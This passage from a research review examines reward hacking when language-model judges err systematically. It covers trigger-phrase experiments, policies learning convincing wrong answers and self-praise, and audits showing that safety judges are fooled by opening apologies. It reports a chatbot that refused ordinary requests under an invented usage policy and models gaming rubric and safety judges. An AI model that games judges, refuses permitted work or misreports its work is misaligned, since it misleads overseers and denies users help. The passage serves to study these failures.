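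Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. Take all the responses that contain a trigger *t*, find the advantage that each would have received from a perfect judge, and average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the trigger and $A^*_i$ is the advantage of response *i* under the perfect judge. Suppose two responses in a group of eight are correct. A perfect judge gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three responses contain the trigger and two of those are correct, *C* is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or 0.96. If all three are wrong, *C* is −0.58.

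To test whether this quantity predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo3-7B in 51 runs, each with a judge that approved any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Before these runs, the model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of responses before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
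| **"to the result"** | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| **"add the first"** | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| **"let me verify"** | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| **"reason step by"** | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread together with correct answers. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. The model rewarded for the more common phrase, "reason step by", ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The model rewarded for the rarer "let me verify" dropped the phrase and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect judge. A rare phrase that usually accompanies wrong answers competes with correct answers, which earn the same reward and are more common. The experiment covered only a narrow range of frequencies, so developers can't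 use it to determine how rare a trigger must be to be safe.

A trigger that the policy never produces does no harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the judge were perfect.

If the same reasoning applies to safeguards, a judge that approves any answer with a safety warning would probably cause a plateau, because a chatbot can add a warning and still give a good answer. A judge that approves any evasive answer could do much more damage, because a reply that evades the doctor's question about sedatives can't also answer it.

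### Why the starting error rate misleads

A judge that wrongly approves fewer responses can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues found this when they halved the range of approximate answers that the judge accepted, so that it approved only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The narrower range did more harm, especially to OLMo3-7B, and could cause a collapse where the wider one caused only a plateau. This is probably because the right answer sits in the middle of the wider range, so aiming for it gives a policy the best chance of approval, whereas with the one-sided range the policy has the best chance if it aims for a wrong answer.

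The damage also depends on how reliably a trigger works. When "python" earned approval for wrong answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen3-1.7B began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger and training was close to ideal. Average rewards help explain this, since a wrong response containing "python" earned 0.5 on average, while an ordinary response earned 1 if it was right. The trigger therefore stops being worthwhile once the policy gets more than about half of its ordinary answers right, whereas a trigger that always works never earns less than a correct answer. This suggests that training on a safety judge is much less dangerous when a trick fools it only occasionally than when it does so every time, provided the policy can learn to do the task properly.

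Systematic wrong rejections were far less harmful, even when they were very common. In one experiment, the judge rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B kept writing in English but inserted repeated words that made the detector misclassify it. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. The models could avoid these rejections because the trigger was in their own responses. If a judge rejected every answer about sedation regardless of wording, a chatbot could not avoid the rejections and would learn nothing useful about the topic.

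The experiments also tested replacing the faulty judge with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect judge on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required it on every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty judge then approved everything, which provided no training signal, so the policies learned only from the steps with the perfect judge. Applying this remedy to a safeguard would require frequent checks by something much more reliable than the usual judge, and developers often use a judge to avoid the cost of such checks.

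### Predicting which mistake a policy will exploit

A policy can exploit a mistake only if it sometimes writes the kind of response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction that a developer can make before training. They define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of times per step that the judge will wrongly reward it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

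where *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* the share of them that show the pattern and FPR the share of those that the judge wrongly approves. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 3% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 4.6. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit it later, if at all.

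Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to produce 14 known patterns at controlled rates, such as claiming to be correct without giving an answer. They then trained it on mathematics problems with GRPO, using seven different judges. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but was the pattern that most often fooled the judge in only 6. The judge's accuracy predicted exploitation even less well. On hard problems, the policy exploited a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs but a 93.3% accurate judge in only one of three, because the more accurate judge was easier to fool with these patterns.

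All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the policy rarely earned approval legitimately. GRPO reinforces rare approvals most strongly, so it reinforced a wrong approval on a hard problem about 2.6 times as strongly as one on an easy problem. Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In several runs, a pattern that fooled the judge more reliably later replaced the original one.

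The fine-tuning was necessary because the patterns were otherwise very rare (19 cases in about 175,000 responses), and policies without it exploited nothing in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore show which known weakness a policy will exploit once it produces the pattern, but not how often policies find new ones by chance. The problem may arise more easily in safety training, since chatbots already refuse some harmless requests. If a judge wrongly approves even a modest share of those refusals, exposure could be high from the start.

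### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Triggers such as "python" are easy to spot once someone reads the responses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which a policy learned to write wrong answers that looked right. The same model, Qwen3-4B, served as policy and judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each round of training had three steps.

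1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The judge approves or rejects each answer without seeing an answer key.
3. DPO trains the policy to prefer approved answers to rejected ones.

Zhou checked the final answers against an answer key that was not used in training and that the judge never saw. Zhou also kept the policy from reasoning at length and had it return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. This lowered its accuracy to about 21%, compared with 84% on a related set of problems when it could reason. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low so that training would have many wrong answers to act on.

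Over two rounds of training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge was already poor before training, when it approved 65% of wrong answers. Training widened the gap between approval and accuracy from 51 percentage points to 74.

Zhou breaks this gap down by kind of mistake. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, then

$$\text{approval rate} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \le 1-a$$

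Wrong approvals widen the gap and wrong rejections narrow it. The gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, because an approval rate can't exceed 100%, and this limit shows how much room there is for exploitation. A policy that is right 20% of the time could have a gap of up to 80 points, while one that is right 84% of the time could have at most 16. When the policy could reason, the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly, there was no inflation.

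Zhou kept the judge unchanged for this measurement, yet its *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.06. If its mistakes had been random, *J* would have stayed the same. Accuracy stayed flat, which is weaker evidence of harm because training on the true answers raised accuracy by only 3 points in the same short time. That control run, however, did not inflate the judge's approvals, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

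The new wrong answers were tidy and slightly shorter, with arithmetic mistakes. They also fooled judges that weren't used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training** | 65% | 91% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 57% | 77% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 48% | 57% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 76% | 92% |
| **Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must approve** | 44% | 55% |

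These figures come from the run that affected the panel least. Averaged over three runs, the panel approved 65% of wrong answers. Zhou attributes this failure to a blind spot that the judges share, because they all assess how plausible an answer looks. The judges tended to approve the same wrong answers, but the larger problem was that each judge approved so many. If their approvals had been unrelated, the panel would still have passed 47% of wrong answers. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised its approval of wrong answers from 41% to 73% and also made a larger judge outside the panel easier to fool.

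Even in this setting, training does not always exploit the judge's mistakes. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approvals became inflated in only three of five runs. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly learned to manipulate small judges but failed to manipulate GPT-4o, so a stronger judge sometimes helps.

Zhou also found the effect without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge picked one per problem. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the true success rate was 20 points for programs chosen at random and 59 points for the judge's picks, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Rejection sampling could widen the gap in the same way.

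### Making the judge answer first

When told to solve each problem itself before grading, the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer first, and counted a response as approved only if its answer matched the judge's. The rate of wrong approvals fell to 1.2% on the same 128 problems, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. Under the first instruction, the policy's answer had apparently influenced the judge.

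The new procedure works because a judge that answers independently approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its rate of wrong approvals therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of them, which gives a limit of 7%.

Zhou also trained a policy with a stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat over the two rounds tested.

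The remedy depends on the judge being able to do the task. On the coding problems, having the judge commit to a solution first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The mathematics setting was also unusually favourable, because the judge could solve most of the problems and Zhou had kept the policy from reasoning. A judge and a policy that reason equally well would probably share more mistakes.

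The method also needs a final answer to compare, and the doctor's question about sedatives has no single correct reply. A safety judge could decide whether the request is harmful before it sees the response, but if it misreads the request, it will commit to the wrong answer.

### Open-ended tasks

Safety judges usually grade free text, and several experiments have looked for exploitation of judges' mistakes in that setting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, much as Egashira and colleagues did in arithmetic. An ordinary judge scored each response from Qwen3-4B against a list of criteria, and a second judge added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. They used four features and two tasks, health questions and general instructions.

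| Feature that earned the bonus | Health questions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Blessing phrases** | Exploited from step 68 | Never exploited |
| **Specific words** | Exploited from step 91 | Exploited from step 116 |
| **A specific format** | Never exploited | Exploited from step 301 |
| **Praise for its own answer** | Exploited from step 460 | Exploited from step 478 |

The policy was quicker to exploit features that had appeared at least as often in good responses as in bad ones early in training. Self-praise was more common in bad responses and took longest to exploit. This pattern fits the idea of conditional advantage, though it rests on only six exploited cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy did not exploit the other two features because it so rarely produced them, and that it might have done so with more training. Although self-praise was exploited late,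 the policy rewarded for it scored 36.1 on a standard test on health questions, down from 42.8 before training, while training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

Policies have also learned to praise their own work without anyone planting a bias. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that early versions of a model trained on graded criteria added claims that they had followed every instruction, which misled the judge. Its developers fine-tuned the judge and added two criteria that check for such claims.

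In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the natural mistakes of two judges on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge for this purpose, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models whether the response really met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

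With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rise could mean that training was exploiting the weak judge's mistakes, but wrong credits also make up more of the total when real improvements run out. Results on a separate medical benchmark suggest real harm. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

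Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited a response that met only part of a criterion, assumed it made a point it never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. A safety judge could easily do the same. If a criterion requires a chatbot to warn about a dangerous dose and explain what to do about it, the judge might approve a reply that gives only the warning.

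A better judge also can't correct criteria that leave out something important. About 90% of the weight in these lists rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues found that frontier models given the list preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the list, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Each setting had only one training run, and the reference was a panel of models, which may have its own blind spots.

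*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before giving a score with judges that don't. The researchers trained small judges of both kinds to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b, and used the small judges to train chatbots on open-ended requests. Chatbots trained with non-reasoning judges ended up with near-perfect scores from those judges but poor scores from the large one. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the problem. Chatbots trained with reasoning judges got high scores from both those judges and the large one, which at first looks like success.

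The researchers read the responses of one such chatbot, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to deceive both judges. It refused ordinary requests, cited a usage policy it had invented to forbid them, and added text assessing its own refusal as correct. All 100 examples they inspected followed this strategy. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against it didn't help. The chatbot also beat a reference model about 90% of the time in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

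This is the open-ended result most relevant to safeguards, because the exploited behaviour was needless refusal. Scores from the large judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a shorter experiment would have missed this result. Agreement with the large judge before training did not predict the outcome. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with it slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, yet the chatbots trained with them behaved very differently.

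### Leaky tests that policies did not exploit

Policies don't exploit every systematic wrong approval. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and the same ones pass every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing a separate set of about 100 tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps each, and fixed the main analysis in advance.

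The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but barely harmed what the policy learned. On new problems, it scored 0.20 points below the policy trained with the stricter tests, and the data make a loss of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Wrong approvals were as common in the first steps as later, and Gupta and Joshi note that the rate still hadn't risen after 800 steps. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so the tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the policy to make more of them.

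Zhang also examined all 2,821 wrong approvals and found that only about 48% went to programs that were really wrong. In the other cases, the stricter tests were at fault or the verdict was open to dispute. A small check before training ran 16 sample programs per problem through both sets of tests, and it predicted fairly well which problems would have the most wrong approvals.

These results most likely differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because these mistakes had no common trigger. "Certainly" earned approval on every question, so each success made the next one more likely. A leaky test lets through a particular bug in a particular program, and learning that bug doesn't help with other problems. Zhang's models were small and the training was short, so larger policies might still find something the leaks have in common.

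For a safeguard, the judge's mistakes to worry about are therefore those that one habit can trigger across many requests. If the judge approves any reply that sounds cautious, a chatbot can use the same tone for every patient and every drug. It would gain little from learning that the judge misses an obscure error about one drug.

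## What safety judges get wrong

Most experiments on exploitation used planted mistakes or judges of mathematics and code. Audits of real safety judges give a better idea of what the judges' mistakes depend on. Some audits compare verdicts with human labels. Others change something irrelevant, such as the opening words of a response, and count how many verdicts change. An opening apology doesn't make dangerous instructions safer, so this kind of test works even when people disagree about what is safe.

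### Apologies and other changes of style

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose models as judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related requests. In one test, the judge compared a response with a copy that differed only superficially, so the right verdict was always a tie. An opening line that apologised and claimed to refuse fooled the judges most. One such response began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supplied the requested tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory.

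GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time. The 98% figure cited earlier comes from this test. It overstates the effect in ordinary use because judges rarely compare two copies of the same text. A more realistic test is to add the apology to all of one model's responses and compare them with another model's. In that test, the apology raised the first model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The table shows five of the judges.

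| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate from an apology | Size of the change from swapping the order | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | +97% | +15 points | 4 points | 67% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | +67% | +10 points | 29 points | 66% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | +66% | +6 points | 18 points | 71% |
| **Command R Plus** | −2% | +1 point | 13 points | 62% |
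| **Command R** | −49% | −8 points | 0 points | 62% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are of little use for assessing current judges. But the table shows that agreement with people is a poor guide to whether style can fool a judge. Apologies barely affected Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement with people among the 11 models. Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones in most families, but they weren't consistently harder to fool.

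A chatbot can exploit the judge's preference for apologies on any topic by adding one sentence, and the rest of the response can stay as harmful as before. A chatbot doesn't choose whether its response comes first or second, so it can't exploit the effect of order in the same way. If the developer shuffles the order, this effect helps good and bad responses equally often, so it behaves like random error.

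Style also affects judges that grade one response at a time. In a 2025 study by Francisco Eiras and colleagues, cited in *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026), small stylistic changes shifted the share of harmful outputs that a judge passed as safe by up to 24 percentage points. Lim and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches judges to recognise polite wording and refusal phrases instead of applying the rules. *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes a set of tests for judges, reports failures after changes in formatting, wording and length. None of the four judges it tested was reliable on all four benchmarks.

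Very little of the disagreement between judges and people is chance variation from one run to the next. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the same comparisons, at most 5.7% of a judge's votes changed, whereas the judges disagreed with people on 29% to 38% of pairs. Asking the judge again would remove few of these disagreements. A classifier could still average them out if they were scattered widely enough over different texts, but the effect of apologies shows that at least some are not.

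### Replies that mix a refusal with something else

A judge can also fail a harmless reply because of what follows the refusal. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 500 verdicts on responses from five models that accept spoken input. The judge was a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to recognise whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request. Human annotators labelled the same responses without seeing the verdicts.

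| | Judge's verdict: safe | Judge's verdict: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label: safe** | 271 | 43 |
| **Human label: unsafe** | 3 | 183 |

The judge wrongly rejected 14% of the safe responses and wrongly approved 2% of the unsafe ones, which gives a *J* of 0.85. All 43 wrongly rejected responses refused clearly, then added harmless material on the same topic, such as an explanation of the danger, advice on prevention or a legitimate alternative. This consistency matters because random mistakes would slow training only slightly. Lin and colleagues think the judge based these rejections on the topic rather than on what the responses said about it.

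A chatbot can avoid this penalty just by changing its style, refusing in one sentence and then stopping. In the arithmetic experiments, wrong rejections did little harm when the policy could avoid whatever triggered them, but here avoiding the trigger means dropping something useful. If someone asks about ways to harm themselves, the advice after the refusal may be the most valuable part of the reply.

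It also matters whether the judge approved most replies of this kind, because a classifier learns the majority label. Lin and colleagues don't report this.

The judges in both studies made mistakes on replies that combined a refusal with something else. Many of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges were too lenient towards harmful content after an apology, while Lin and colleagues' judge was too strict about harmless content after a refusal.

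*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in smaller judges, which often overlooked refusals that were indirect or came with partial help. Some models also misread their own family's answers to harmful requests as refusals. When the judge and chatbot come from the same family, the chatbot's usual way of writing can therefore be enough to get a harmful answer approved. The evidence is thin, because the human labels covered only 10 prompts across 20 systems and the comparison within families used ChatGPT-5's verdicts as the reference.

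### Accuracy near chance on flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the most pessimistic audit, tested four open models with 100 harmful requests, sent both directly and with several kinds of prompting designed to overcome refusals. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. They labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' ratings, they agreed with 95% on whether the output was harmful.

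Four safety judges had an average accuracy below 60% on 2,746 labeled outputs, half of them harmful. Guessing would give 50%. A judge's accuracy could also depend on which model wrote the output. On direct requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Moving the cut-off wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's outputs, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful output above a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the kind of prompting.

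To save effort, the researchers had people label only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag the whole balanced sample and be right about exactly half of it, however accurate it was elsewhere. The low scores therefore show that the four judges were bad at recognising StrongREJECT's wrong flags, not that they were close to guessing on everything they grade. The audit can't reveal harm that StrongREJECT missed, so it provides little evidence about wrong approvals in general.

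The paper is also inconsistent about how many flags were wrong. It gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. If so, people overturned 78% of StrongREJECT's flags as wrong rejections.

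Even that could happen with a good judge if harmful outputs were rare. Suppose 2 of every 100 outputs are harmful, and a judge flags both of them along with 7 of the 98 harmless ones. Then 78% of its flags are wrong, although its *J* is 0.93. The researchers say that the vast majority of attempts produced nothing harmful, so wrong flags could have made up much of the sample even if the judge flagged only a small share of the harmless outputs.

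The audit gives stronger evidence that the mistakes are systematic. Accuracy varied widely between requests, and on several the judges were almost unanimous but wrong. Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. That figure is partly inflated because those requests were picked after the results were known, but random mistakes would not produce near-unanimous errors on particular requests.

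A chatbot can't trigger the mistakes that depend on the request. It might be able to trigger those that depend on how a model writes, but the audit doesn't identify which features of the writing mattered.

### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

Developers often assume that a judge will apply whatever rules they put in its instructions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety classifiers. In most of the tests, the judges had to decide whether a user's request was safe.

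The judges did use new facts. On 194 English requests that depended on slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations had little effect.

Changing the rules had much less influence on the judges' verdicts. Alloula and colleagues wrote a standard set of rules covering five sensitive topics, then two variants. Under one variant, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sex was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of the five topics was unsafe, even neutral information. On requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under the variants, but only about 5% did. Leaving out the rules changed average accuracy by no more than about two points, which suggests that the judges were mostly applying a definition they had learned in training.

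The judges could follow unusual rules when these didn't conflict with that definition. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them correctly classified over 95% of a set of texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Alloula and colleagues also removed the idea of safety from the original task and asked the judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, defined by the same rules. This more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed under the two variants. The table shows *J*, calculated from the judges' average accuracy on the multilingual requests.

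| Rules | *J* with "safe" and "unsafe" | *J* with "1" and "2" |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| **Self-harm allowed, sexual content banned** | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| **Every mention of a sensitive topic banned** | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With neutral labels, the judges applied the first variant as well as they applied the standard rules. The gain on the stricter variant is too small to mean much because those results varied widely between runs. When the judges graded responses to the same requests under the stricter variant, neutral labels lowered *J* from 0.37 to about zero. Changing more verdicts therefore didn't always make the verdicts more accurate.

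Some of a judge's mistakes are systematic and occur mostly on topics where the developer's rules differ from common ones. A hospital might permit detailed questions about sedation, but the judge might still apply the rules for a general chatbot. The judge will be too strict where the developer has relaxed the rules and too lax where the developer has tightened them. A chatbot can't trigger these mistakes through its style.

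*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found judges far more responsive to changes in their rules. Four small commercial models judged records of AI agents' actions, and replacing strict rules with lenient ones changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. This may be compatible with Alloula and colleagues' result, because Weng and colleagues changed how much risk the rules tolerated, while one of Alloula and colleagues' variants reversed the usual treatment of whole topics. Judges may have learned how topics are usually treated more firmly than any particular level of acceptable risk, though neither study tests this.

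Weng and colleagues also reworded the rules without changing their meaning, and three annotators confirmed that each version was equivalent. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when they reran the judge. Moving the exceptions to the start was the most disruptive edit for three of the four judges. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond those from rerunning it.

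If a developer chooses one wording for the judge's instructions before training, the mistakes that wording causes will persist throughout the run, even though they may look random.

The wording of the rules can also change the direction of a judge's mistakes. Lim and colleagues had several judges assess the same 520 responses about financial crime and regulation under three sets of criteria. Llama-Guard-3-8B was right 60% of the time with criteria about breaking a stated policy, and 84% of the time with criteria written for finance. Their figures imply that with the policy criteria, it approved only about 23% of the safe responses and 16% of the unsafe ones, a *J* of 0.07. With the finance criteria, it approved about 68% of the safe responses and 5% of the unsafe ones, a *J* of 0.63.

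Each response had only one human label, but the three sets of criteria covered slightly different questions, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. This probably explains little of the difference, because the accuracy of gpt-oss-20B, which reasons before it answers, varied by less than 1.4 points across the same three sets.

### Mistakes and disputes

Comparisons with human labels count every disagreement as the judge's mistake, but sometimes the judge and the annotators were following different rules. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's annotators had detailed training on what counts as safe, while the judges had a short question and a few examples. The annotators were also encouraged to pick the better response when two were equally safe, whereas the judges had to call a tie. Even a judge that assessed safety perfectly would have disagreed with the annotators on some pairs. No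 judge agreed with people on more than 59% of the pairs about self-harm, but that figure doesn't show how often the judges were wrong.

Judge models' ratings differ more on harm than on refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* used two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to grade responses from 21 chatbots. The judges' estimates of how often each chatbot needlessly refused had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often it gave a harmful answer had a correlation of only 0.356. On one benchmark, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%.

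The judges disagreed most about replies with disclaimers or partial help, where people also define harm differently. One of the researchers inspected 50 disputed cases and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those numbers are hard to interpret because the researcher must have agreed with both judges on at least 38 cases, even though the judges supposedly disagreed on all 50.

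People can also disagree with the rules behind the human labels. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. So did replies that gave some relevant information with heavy caveats. A developer who cares mainly about practical danger might label many of these replies safe, and some of the judges' correct flags would then count as wrong rejections.

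Other differences are cultural. Alloula and colleagues point out that a request about alcohol may be unacceptable in many Arabic-speaking countries and unremarkable elsewhere.

Labelling each case twice, under a strict and a lenient reading of the rules, can help separate mistakes from disputes. ASSEBench, one of the benchmarks Weng and colleagues used, has both labels for its safety cases, and they differ on about 10% of them. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 such cases, gets the 900 clear ones right and takes the strict view of the 100 where the labels differ. It scores 100% against the strict labels and 90% against the lenient ones, where all its apparent mistakes are wrong rejections. A one-sided error rate may therefore simply mean that the judge is stricter than the labellers. That explanation doesn't fit the 43 refusals in Lin and colleagues' check, because the added material was harmless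 on any ordinary reading.

Using the double labels, Weng and colleagues found that judges were inconsistent on clear cases as well as disputed ones. Depending on the judge, between 18% and 43% of all verdict changes happened on clear cases, after edits that preserved the rules' meaning. For GPT-5.6-sol the share was 31%, although it changed few verdicts overall. The researchers deliberately made half of their ASSEBench sample ambiguous, so in ordinary use, where most cases are clear, a larger share of the changes would probably be plain mistakes.

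## What happens to safeguards trained on a judge's verdicts

Audits show where safety judges make mistakes, but not whether a safeguard trained on their verdicts makes the same ones. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) gave an early sign that it might. A model used written principles to compare pairs of responses to harmful requests, and Anthropic trained a reward model on its choices. When a chatbot was trained against this reward model for too long, it became harsh with people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. Anthropic rewrote some of the principles and made the preference labels less extreme.

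Like "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiments, a kind phrase fits almost any request and is easy for the chatbot to add. It's unclear whether the model that compared the responses overrated such phrases or the reward model exaggerated a reasonable preference for kindness.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Newer methods often take the reward directly from a guard model, a classifier built to recognise harmful text. In Self-RedTeam, a method by Liu and colleagues, one model plays two roles against itself, and the reward is built from three yes-or-no verdicts. They used 26,000 starting requests, half of them harmful. Each round has four steps.

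1. The attacker rewrites a starting request to make it harder to handle. A harmful request should stay harmful and a harmless one harmless.
2. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. WildGuard, a guard model, decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The defender earns the reward described earlier and the attacker earns the opposite, plus small amounts for correct formatting and for keeping the request's original label. Both rewards update the same model.

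The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe response, which scores −1, to some request. The attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's average score to −1. But a defender that always refuses scores at least 0, so the defender would gain by switching to refusal, which means the pair was not an equilibrium.

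The proof uses only the judge's score, so the guarantee covers responses that are safe "as judged by a reward model", including harmful ones that the judge approves. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger version that covers every response the defender might give, not just the average, but it also defines a safe response as one with a reward of at least 0. In the paper's training runs, a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a harmless one earns 1 for harmlessness and loses 0.5 for not refusing, so its total of 0.5 meets the definition of safe.

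Whether Self-RedTeam's defender would learn such answers depends on which verdicts are wrong. The table gives the rewards on a harmful request, assuming each part of the reward is worth 1.

| What the judge gets wrong | Reward for a harmful answer | Reward for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | −2 | +2 |
| **Misses the harm in the answer** | 0 | +2 |
| **Misses the harm and takes the answer for a refusal** | +2 | +2 |
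| **Misses the harm and labels the request harmless** | +2 | 0 |

It isn't enough for the judge to miss the harm, because refusing still scores higher. The judge has to make a second mistake. That could easily happen with an answer that opens with an apology, since the apology could affect both verdicts on the reply.

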